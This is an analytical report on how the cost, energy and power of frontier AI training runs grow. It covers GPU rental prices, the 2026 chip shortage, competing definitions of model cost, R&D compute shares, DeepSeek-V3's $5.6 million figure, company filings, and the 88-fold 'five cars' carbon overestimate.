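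Developers also pay very different prices for the same computing performance in the same quarter. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, against 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Most of the money still went to Nvidia, which charges a high margin. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay something closer to the cost of production, and Epoch warns that this makes their chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer. Google does get the saving, though, and its advantage over a buyer of GB300s equals about 2.3 years of progress at the average rate. A multiplier can still describe how Google's costs grow from one model to the next, but applying it to a competitor's cost would greatly overestimate Google's.

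### Rental prices and the shortage of 2026

Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025, just before the market changed. It also uses purchase prices, and H100 rents fell much faster than those. In Epoch's data, the price of a new H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. In the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle of the range for a one-year H100 contract fell from $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, about a fifth each year.

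Five months of scarcity then reversed more than a year of falling prices. By March 2026 the one-year price was back at $2.35, its level in the second quarter of 2024. That same month, SemiAnalysis found that H100s, H200s and B200s had become almost impossible to rent for any term, and that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to drop sharply once the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

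Demand for AI services was one cause, and the price of memory was another. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of server memory were on track to reach about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5 in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the components. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made chips even scarcer and pushed rents up further.

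Rents for newer chips kept rising for much of the year. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which cites the data firm Silicon Data, reports that the spot price of a B200 was 28% higher in November than in May, and that prices for one-year and two-year contracts had risen 22% and 14%. Anyone who expected operations per dollar to grow 49% a year would have predicted an 18% fall in the price per operation over those six months. A developer renting B200s on the spot market paid 56% more per operation than that forecast implied.

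By late November there were signs that rents were starting to fall. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on SemiAnalysis and press reports, SpaceX cut the rent on smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. An index of actual deals showed B300 rents down 24% since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Scarcity reversed the earlier decline in rents in 2026. Prices have since fallen for only a few weeks, after mostly rising for a year, so it's too early to tell whether that decline has resumed or where rents will settle.

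The market price is also hard to determine. In mid-October 2026 an index of H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) found that Amazon's cloud service charged $6.88 on demand and $5.97 for capacity booked and prepaid. Parekh gives a going rate of $6.53 for the H200, more than twice the index price for the H100. Differences in the sellers and terms that the indexes cover seem a more likely explanation for that gap than the H200's extra memory alone.

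Few of these prices apply directly to a large training run. SemiAnalysis says AI labs mostly sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, so a model may be trained in 2026 on hardware priced in 2023 or 2024. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that end-user prices are no guide to hardware costs either, because the price of AI output fell in 2026 while chip rents rose.

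The shortage also made the cost of renting chips and the amortised cost of owning them diverge, after the two had grown together since 2016. When chips are scarce, renting them costs more, but owned chips keep more of their value, so a training run uses up less of their purchase price. Between early 2023 and March 2026, the one-year rent for an H100 fell by only about 8% a year, while Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses 28% of its value a year. If resale values followed rents, an owner's amortised cost was well below what their formula gives, while renters were paying more.

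### Pricing a run of 10²⁶ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit numbers is about the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at peak, and a B200 does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵. At 30% utilisation, the run would take 93 million chip-hours on H100s or 41 million on B200s. At 50%, it would take 56 million on H100s or 25 million on B200s.

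The table shows what these hours cost at a low and a high rent for each chip. For the H100, the low rent is the one-year contract price from October 2025, and the high rent is the deal price from October 2026. For the B200, the low rent is SemiAnalysis' index value for April 2026, and the high rent is the midpoint of SpaceX's new range for Blackwell chips.

| Chip and hourly rent | Cost at 30% utilisation | Cost at 50% utilisation |
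| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 at $1.70 | $157 million | $94 million |
| H100 at $2.74 | $254 million | $152 million |
| B200 at $3.68 | $151 million | $91 million |
| B200 at $11 | $453 million | $272 million |

The highest cost is five times the lowest for the same number of operations. Most of the difference comes from rent, since the high B200 rent is three times the low one.

The newer chip is not always cheaper to train on. A B200 is 2.25 times as fast as an H100, so it saves money only if it rents for less than 2.25 times as much. If an H100 rents for $2.74, the break-even rent for a B200 is about $6.20. A developer paying SpaceX's price would have spent less using H100s, if it could find enough of them and was willing to use more than twice as many chips.

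Owning new H100s, at $1.28 an hour, would lower the cost of the run to between $71 million and $118 million, before electricity and the network between servers. Using 8-bit numbers throughout could halve any of these figures, if utilisation didn't fall. The cheapest rental in the table would then cost about $45 million, a tenth of the most expensive one.

A forecaster can usually narrow this range. If a developer keeps the same supplier, contract and number format, the price it pays will vary much less from one model to the next, so a multiplier based on its own past costs avoids most of the spread in the table. Comparing costs between developers is riskier, because two runs of 10²⁶ operations could differ tenfold in cost, and someone who saw only the bills might think one model was a full generation ahead of the other.

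## What counts as the cost of a model, and what the dollar record shows

The prices in that calculation cover a single final training run. Figures quoted for "the cost of a model" often cover more, such as the experiments before the run, the researchers' pay or the entire cluster. For the same model, the broadest figure can be twenty times the narrowest.

### Five prices for GPT-4

The estimates that Cottier and colleagues made for GPT-4 are detailed enough to price it under each of the common definitions.

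| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| Final run: amortised hardware plus energy | $40 million |
| Final run at rental prices | about $80 million |
| Hardware for the whole development, amortised | $90 million |
| Whole development, including energy and research staff | about $140–190 million |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $800 million |

The second row doubles the first, in line with the average ratio between the two methods. Public rental prices tend to overstate what large developers pay, because these developers can negotiate much lower prices or own their chips.

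The third row adds the compute for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues had no direct figure for GPT-4, so they scaled up the compute of the final run by a factor based on other models. Smaller versions of GPT-3 had added at least 14% to the compute of the main run. Meta put the total cost of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, at about twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an open model of similar size, smaller versions took 63% of the compute. From such cases, Cottier and colleagues chose a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2.

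Staff costs are harder to estimate. The study counted the 284 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4 and assumed that each worked between 5% and 80% of full time, at a median pay of $330,000 a year including equity. Across the four models it examined this way, hardware made up between 47% and 64% of the full development cost. Dividing $90 million by those shares gives the range in the fourth row.

None of the five figures includes buying training data, putting up the data centre or paying the people who run it.

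Estimates of $40 million, $80 million and "more than $100 million" for GPT-4 can therefore be consistent, because they can use different definitions of cost. Cottier and colleagues conclude that developing a frontier model already costs over $100 million, and Amodei gave a round figure of $100 million for the most expensive models of 2023. Readers can't infer the definition from the size of a figure either, because the study's 90% interval for an amortised cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For GPT-4 that is $12 million to $160 million, which includes the rental figure, the hardware cost of the whole development and part of the range for the cost with staff.

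Mixing definitions of cost can make a forecast wrong by years. At growth of 2.4 times a year, a cost of $40 million takes about 1.6 years to reach $165 million, the middle of the range for the whole development, and 3.4 years to reach $800 million.

### Forty-one models since 2015

The growth rate of 2.4 times a year comes from the longest record of training costs in dollars. Cottier and colleagues started with 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and December 2023. Of these, 41 were among the ten largest by compute when released. The 90% interval for these 41 models is 2.0 to 2.9. An earlier summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), counted 45 models and found the same rate, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

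For the amortised cost, they counted the chips, the rest of the server, a share for networking and the electricity. For the rental cost, they multiplied chip-hours by the price of a chip under a three-year contract, which they judged closest to what developers are quoted. They applied the third method, which covers a model's whole development, including staff, only to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which are too few models to estimate a growth rate.

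On average, chips made up only 44% of the amortised cost of a final run. The rest of the server, including the seller's markup, accounted for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. If only the chips halved in price, the run would cost 22% less.

Energy's share falls to between 2% and 6% when the total covers the whole development of a model. The two figures are compatible, since the second is a share of a total that includes staff costs and comes from four models instead of 41. Under either definition of cost, doubling electricity prices would raise the total by less than a tenth.

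Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against only two models whose developers had disclosed both the hardware and the cost. OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to Meta's training log, while the study's methods gave $1.5 million at rental prices and $0.7 million amortised. Dividing the BLOOM project's grant in proportion to energy use gives a cost of about $1.2 million for that model, while the corresponding estimates were about $2 million and $0.8 million. The estimates were all within a factor of three, but both runs cost far less than frontier runs do today.

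The cost figures for Google's models are the weakest part of the record. Google had never sold its own chips, called TPUs, so they had no purchase price. The study used about $5,000 per chip, a figure between the cost of making a TPU, a little over $2,000, and the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip, around $10,000 to $12,000. At that price, Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. This was a quarter less than GPT-4, the previous record-holder for compute, even though Gemini Ultra used an estimated 2.4 times as much.

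### Why growth rates differ

Published estimates of cost growth range from 1.6 to 3.5 times a year, and several come from Epoch AI. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), written for Epoch AI, Cottier found growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1 times, across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. For large-scale systems since September 2015, he found only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6 times. Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is 3.5 times a year.

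| Sample | Growth per year | Growth over 2.8 years (GPT-3 to GPT-4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale systems, 2015–2022 (2023 study) | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Ten largest at release, late 2015–2023, amortised | 2.4 | 12 |
| The same, at rental prices | 2.5 | 13 |
| The same, amortised, without TPU models | 3.0 | 22 |
| All 124 systems, 2009–2022 (2023 study) | 3.1 | 24 |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 3.5 | 33 |

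"Ten times per generation" is a decent summary of the second and third rows, but the last row implies a multiplier of more than thirty. The rate depends much more on which models and years are included than on whether costs are amortised or rental.

Including early game-playing systems lowers the estimated growth rate of cost, just as it does for compute. Epoch's compute growth rates were 3.3 times a year for the ten largest models with AlphaGo, 4.2 without it and 5.0 for the largest language models. Dividing each by 1.38, the annual price-performance growth behind the study's depreciation rate, gives cost growth of 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 times a year. The range from 2.4 to 3.6 is almost exactly the gap between the 2024 study's figure and Epoch's current one. The match is partly coincidental, because the periods don't line up exactly, but it suggests that a change of sample can account for the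 whole difference without any acceleration in spending.

Leaving out TPU models raises the rate to 3.0, partly for a similar reason. This removes AlphaZero, one of the early game-playing systems, and Google's cheaply trained recent models, and both omissions make the trend steeper.

The 3.1 in Cottier's earlier study probably has another source. The study's full sample goes back to 2009, when researchers trained notable models on one or two graphics cards, and costs could rise very fast from a low base. The slower rate for large-scale systems excludes that early growth. In 2023, a forecaster interested in the next frontier model had good reason to prefer the slower rate, but it would have been too low.

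### The share of research spending that goes into final runs

The final training run can be a small part of what a developer spends on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of this went into the final runs of the models it released over the following months.

The $5 billion is based on two leaked figures, $3 billion for "training" and $1 billion for "research". OpenAI had spread its research spending over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch assumed two years, so the actual research spending would have been $2 billion. The total would be $4 billion if the period were one year and $6 billion if it were three. The leaked figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

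GPT-4.5 had the largest final run in that period. Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges give 185 million chip-hours at $2.12 each, or about $390 million. Using the low end of all three ranges gives $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion. If the $390 million estimate is about right, GPT-4.5 accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final runs but only about 8% of its R&D compute budget.

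Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so outsiders could check whether OpenAI was unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) converted the models' training compute into dollars and compared it with the disclosed budgets.

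| Company | R&D compute spending | Share in final runs | Budget as a multiple of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

The rest went into experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family the share drops to 12%, but that is a lower bound because the budget still includes Hailuo's experiments, which could not be separated out.

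Denain and Wu had reason to expect final runs to take a larger share of spending at companies behind the frontier, which can copy what works and skip many failed experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so the three cases are inconclusive. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a long final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

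All three multiples in the table are at or above the top of the 1.2–4 range that Cottier and colleagues assumed for GPT-4. The two measures differ, since a company's annual research budget also covers work on later models and ideas that fail. But a developer must pay for these too, and if they belong in the cost of a model, the $140–190 million figure for GPT-4 is too low. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a $40 million final run would imply about $400 million of R&D compute.

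### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In the technical report, it said training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek added that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data.

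The number is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100, and 2.788 million hours at that speed would yield 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek therefore needed to reach 33% of the 16-bit peak, which is within the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on these chips. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which made that figure easier to reach.

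In January 2025, when DeepSeek's next model, R1, drew worldwide attention, many commentators mistakenly compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American developers were spending. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 was about 900 times as large, but it covered a year of research, while DeepSeek's figure covered only V3's final training run. A fairer comparison is with the final run of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in the same year as V3. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation and the same $2 per GPU-hour, that run would have cost $14 million to $70 million, or 2.5 to 13 times as much as V3's.

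DeepSeek's costs grow similarly under broader definitions. If its final run took the same share of R&D compute as at the three companies above, its total R&D compute budget would be $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. If each chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, and networking made up 19% of the total, as Cottier and colleagues assume, the cluster would cost about $90 million to buy. The run would have occupied it for 57 days.

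A low price like V3's doesn't by itself refute a growth trend for the largest runs. At rental prices, V3 cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-4, mostly because it used less than a sixth as much compute. Each operation also cost about half as much. V3 was among the most capable models at its release but far from the most compute-intensive, so its cost belongs in a different data series from GPT-4's.

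### What company accounts reveal about one model

Developers' total spending has become much easier to observe than the cost of any particular run. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, on 26 October 2026. It reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing a week later added the third quarter, when the expense reached $9.863 billion according to the investor-research site Sacra, more than in the entire first half.

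Price was part of the reason, because the third quarter included $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. Anthropic said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year terms (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the premium were 50%, for example, the same computing on long contracts would have cost $1.7 billion less. Spending therefore grew faster than the amount of computing it bought, and a multiplier fitted to these quarters would mix higher prices with growth in computing.

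The compute expense covers serving customers as well as research and training. If customers double their use of a company's models, its compute bill will rise even if it trains nothing new. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter.

An outsider can try to estimate the cost of the final runs from the total, but has to take the missing shares from elsewhere. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts reports that Anthropic's whole compute bill that year was just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, which comes to at least $6.4 billion. The later filing supports this, since it shows $4.4 billion for the first nine months of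 2025, with about $2 billion of it in the third quarter. Training would then have been at most 64% of the bill.

If 50% to 64% of the $8.945 billion went to research and training, and final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of that, as at the three companies above, Anthropic would have spent $430 million to $1.3 billion on final runs in half a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper limit for most of its 2026 models, costs $91 million to $453 million at the rents discussed earlier, so the money would pay for one to fourteen such runs. The accounts limit what Anthropic can have spent, but that limit is far above the likely cost of a single model.

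Spending commitments are an even less direct measure of what a model costs. Anthropic has signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that expensive short-term compute may explain the rush to sign. The contracts run for up to two decades and will pay for many generations of models and for serving all their users.

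OpenAI's figures have the same limits and are less well documented. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. That figure covers every use of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. If spending was split the same way as compute, R&D compute cost about $8 billion in 2025, a little below the $9 billion of earlier projections.

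Company accounts are more informative about how spending is split between compute and staff. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. In Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, compute was 56% of operating expenses, even though those included a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Forecasts based on compute alone therefore cover the largest part of a developer's spending but leave out a good deal of it.

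### Which costs have followed a steady multiplier

The table compares the definitions. The costs of the two final training runs are based on rental prices, with GPT-4's at $80 million. Grok 4's cost is Epoch's estimate of 246 million chip-hours at $2 each, although xAI owned much of its hardware.

| Cost | From | To | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final run, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | $80 million | $390 million | 2.2 |
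| Final run, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | $80 million | $490 million | 2.2 |
| Development hardware, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | $4 million | $90 million | 3.0 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 to 2025 | $5 billion | $8 billion | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 to 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16 billion | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2025 to 2026 (planned) | $16 billion | $50 billion | 3.1 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, first nine months of 2025 to 2026 | $4.4 billion | $18.8 billion | 4.3 |

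Only the cost of the final training run for the largest models has grown by anything like a steady multiplier. It grew by a factor of 2.4 or 2.5 a year from 2016 to 2023, depending on the method, and the two later models are close to that trend. Extending the rental trend of 2.5 times a year from GPT-4 gives $670 million for Grok 4, about a third more than the estimate. Epoch's current rate of 3.5 times a year gives almost $1.5 billion, three times the estimate. The starting point explains part of that gap, because GPT-4 was the most expensive model of its time, and growth measured from a record high tends to look slow.

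Even this multiplier describes a trend with a lot of scatter. The fitted line in Cottier and colleagues' study explains 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the remaining 42% adds uncertainty to a forecast for any particular model. The multiplier also doesn't carry over to successive generations from a single developer. OpenAI's final-run cost rose about fivefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, then probably fell with GPT-5, which used less compute. The company's total compute spending more than doubled in the year of that probable fall.

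There is too little data to test a multiplier on the broader definitions of cost. The record covers only two yearly changes in OpenAI's total spending, one of them planned, and one change in its R&D compute, calculated from two leaked or projected figures. These totals grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3 a year, and they depend on customer demand and contract terms as well as the size of the next model. Anthropic's compute expense more than quadrupled in 2026 while most of its new models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, so a multiplier based on its accounts would have badly overestimated their training cost.

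## How much power and energy training runs use

Electricity makes up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a model, but it can still limit the size of a training run because the developer needs enough power in one place at one time.

Power is the rate at which a cluster uses electricity, measured in watts or megawatts (MW, millions of watts). Energy is the total electricity it uses over the run. A cluster that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). The grid connection has to be large enough to supply the power, while the electricity bill depends mainly on the energy.

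### From chips to megawatt-hours

The energy of a training run is:

energy = number of chips × power per chip × overhead × time

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of its server. Overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. An overhead of 1.10 means cooling and electrical losses add 10% to the computing equipment's use.

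Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues applied this formula to GPT-3 in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). OpenAI told them that each V100 drew 330 watts and that the overhead factor was 1.10. At those values, 10,000 chips draw 3.6 MW and use about 1,290 MWh over 14.8 days. They guessed the number of chips based on an Nvidia press release, but the energy doesn't depend on it, because a thousand chips would have drawn a tenth of the power for ten times as long.

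*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, puts GPT-4's training power at 22 MW and the length of the run at 90 to 100 days, which works out to 48,000 to 53,000 MWh. Epoch AI's database lists 19 MW, which would make the total 41,000 to 46,000 MWh. Both power figures are peaks, so the true energy use was probably lower.

xAI has not published an energy total for Grok 4, but Epoch's estimate of 246 million H100 chip-hours allows a calculation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. According to EPRI, the rest of the server roughly doubles that, and the data centre adds another 10 to 30%. This fits xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which had a peak capacity of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, Grok 4 took 369,000 MWh. Epoch's power estimate for Grok 3 is only 110 MW. If that covers the same 100,000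 chips, each drew 1.1 kilowatts, and Grok 4 took 271,000 MWh. Either way, it used more than 200 times as much energy as GPT-3. At 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $32 million to $44 million, less than a tenth of the run's estimated rental price.

The power used to train Grok 4 is harder to estimate than the energy. xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in 2025, and EPRI could not tell how many were online during training. The same chip-hours could have come from 102 days at 150 MW or 51 days at 300 MW.

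### Why energy grows more slowly than compute

Energy also equals training compute divided by the number of operations a cluster performs per joule (one watt for one second). In growth rates:

growth in energy = growth in training compute ÷ growth in operations per joule

EPRI gives two estimates for the second term, energy efficiency. Nine widely used AI chips released since 2019 improved by 40% a year (interval 30 to 60%), while a larger sample of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 improved by 26% a year (interval 23 to 29%). The nine chips are closer to what frontier developers buy, but the sample is small. Recent chips don't settle which estimate is better. Nvidia's B200 performs about 62% more operations per joule than the H100 of two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year, while Google's TPU v6 improved on the TPU v5e by 67% after little more than a year. If compute grows 5 times a year, energy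 use grows 3.6 times a year at EPRI's higher rate and 4.0 times at its lower rate.

Power grows more slowly still, because longer runs spread the energy over more time. EPRI's example divides compute growth of 4 times a year by 1.26 for longer runs and 1.4 for better chips, which leaves power growth of 2.27 times a year. This is close to the measured trend, which EPRI reports as 2.1 times a year over the past 15 years for models among the ten largest at release, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.3. Epoch AI gets the same rate from 45 frontier models, with an interval of 1.9 to 2.2. Other samples give rates from 1.8 for all notable models to 2.2 for the five largest.

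The table compares these rates with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its last column uses Epoch's power estimates, 4.8 MW for GPT-3 and 19 MW for GPT-4, and run lengths of 14.8 and 95 days.

| | Growth per year | Growth over 2.8 years | GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 5 | 91 | 68 |
| Energy | 3.6 | 36 | 25 |
| Power | 2.1 | 8 | 4 |

The rate for energy may be a little high, because multiplying the growth in power by the growth in run length, which Epoch AI puts at 1.4 times a year, gives only 2.9 times a year. At these rates, "ten times per generation" is about right for energy if generations are two years apart, and for power if they are three years apart. Someone who assumed that power grows as fast as compute would have expected GPT-4 to need a cluster of more than 300 MW.

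Power may not keep growing so much more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI, over ten years better hardware cut the power needed for a given amount of compute 12-fold, lower-precision number formats cut it 8-fold, and longer runs cut it 4-fold. There is little room left to lower precision or lengthen runs. If only the hardware gains continued and compute still grew 4-fold a year, power would grow 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

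EPRI allows for part of this. It assumes that run length will grow by only 10 to 20% a year and forecasts that power will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW) in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. A weakness, which EPRI acknowledges, is that the terms depend on one another. A developer that can't make its runs longer might build a bigger cluster or accept less compute. More efficient chips might lead to larger runs instead of lower power.

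The highest recorded power draw for a training run has not risen so far. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which charts Epoch's data, still shows a maximum of just over 100 MW in August 2026. EPRI's growth rates would have put it at roughly 330 to 490 MW by then. As with compute, though, the data may be missing larger runs.

### An estimate that was 88 times too high

All these calculations depend on knowing what a developer actually ran. The best-known mistake in this area came from getting that wrong.

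*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the energy use and emissions of several language-processing models and of a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a good one. Google researchers had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the Transformer design behind today's language models. Their search ran for 979 million training steps.

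Strubell and colleagues did not run the search themselves, so they had to reconstruct it. The large version of the original Transformer had taken 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. At that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours. The eight chips and their server drew about 1.515 kilowatts, and the average data centre had an overhead of 1.58:

274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh, or 656 MWh

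At average US emissions per kilowatt-hour, this came to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

The search had really used 7.5 MWh. Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind it, knew the hardware and the data centre and had measured the power. The overestimate had four parts, which multiply to 88:

| What Strubell and colleagues assumed | What Google did | Overestimate |
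| --- | --- | --- |
| The large Transformer at every step | A smaller version | 2.3× |
| 32,768 tokens per step | 4,096 tokens | 8× |
| P100 chips | Google's TPU v2 chips, which did more work per joule | 3.3× |
| An overhead of 1.58 | An overhead of 1.10 | 1.4× |

The first two account for a factor of 18.7. The Google researchers had tested candidates on a small stand-in for the real task to save money, and scaled up only the best. Patterson and colleagues concede that this information was scattered over several subsections of the original paper.

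In the 2019 paper, Strubell and colleagues also estimated that the search would take 32,623 TPU-hours on Google's own chips, against 2.2 million P100-hours. That 67-fold gap was a warning sign, because it is far too large for two chips of about the same age. They gave no energy figure for the TPU version because Google hadn't published the chip's power, which Patterson and colleagues later measured at 208 watts. That figure and the same overhead of 1.58 give an estimate of 10.7 MWh for the TPU version, which is only about 40% too high.

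Readers then added a much larger error by mistaking the search for the training of a single model. Developers run a search once and can reuse the resulting design many times. The 2019 paper made this mistake easy by listing the search under the heading "Training one model", although its estimate for training the large Transformer without a search was about 3,300 times lower. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) calculate that training the Evolved Transformer itself took 120 TPU-hours and cost $40. "Five cars" is therefore too high by a factor of 120,000 as an estimate of its training emissions.

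The number spread anyway. A co-author posted the table on Twitter, and *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* picked it up. By 2022, more than 1,250 papers had cited the study for AI's carbon emissions. One article extrapolated from it to a future model that would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Four years after the correction, *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell also co-authored, examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption and found that nine still repeated the claim about five cars.

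By then "five cars" was too low for large models. GPT-3's training emitted an estimated 552 tonnes, almost twice as much. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Google reports 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3 family, 40 times the five-car figure. No fixed number could have stayed accurate for long while energy use was growing about threefold a year. Applying a multiplier to the five-car figure would not have corrected it, because a multiplier carries an error in the starting value through every later generation. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, an 88-fold error equals three and a half years of growth.

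In the 2022 article that explained the mistake, Patterson and colleagues also predicted that total carbon emissions from training would level off and then fall before 2030 if the whole field adopted efficient models, chips and data centres. They had good evidence for the efficiency gains. About 18 months after GPT-3, Google's GLaM outperformed it with 2.8 times less energy, and machine learning stayed at 10 to 15% of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021. But energy per frontier run has risen greatly since GPT-3 because developers used the gains to train bigger models. This rise shows that efficiency at a fixed quality is a poor guide to how much energy the next frontier model will use, though it doesn't refute a conditional forecast about carbon.

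### Why power arrives in steps

Electricity is such a small part of the total cost that developers can afford to pay much more to get it sooner. The first Colossus cluster drew 5% of the local utility's peak power. When xAI doubled the site, it ran gas generators while it waited for a 300 MW grid supply. Epoch AI argues in a December 2025 article, collected in *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

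Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026. The power capacity of the largest single site has grown 2.3 times a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, which is close to the trend for training runs. An individual developer's capacity grows in jumps, however. If a developer with a 300 MW site opens one of 1 GW, the power available for a run more than triples at once, a change that would take 17 months at the average rate. A multiplier that matches long-run growth can therefore be wrong about the date of the next large run by more than a year.

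Because gigawatt sites are slow to build, forecasters can also do better than a multiplier for the next two years by adding up the power of sites that are under construction or about to start. At typical building times, any gigawatt site that will open by the end of 2028 must already be at one of those stages, so the total gives a rough ceiling on the power available for training.

### Data centre capacity and single runs

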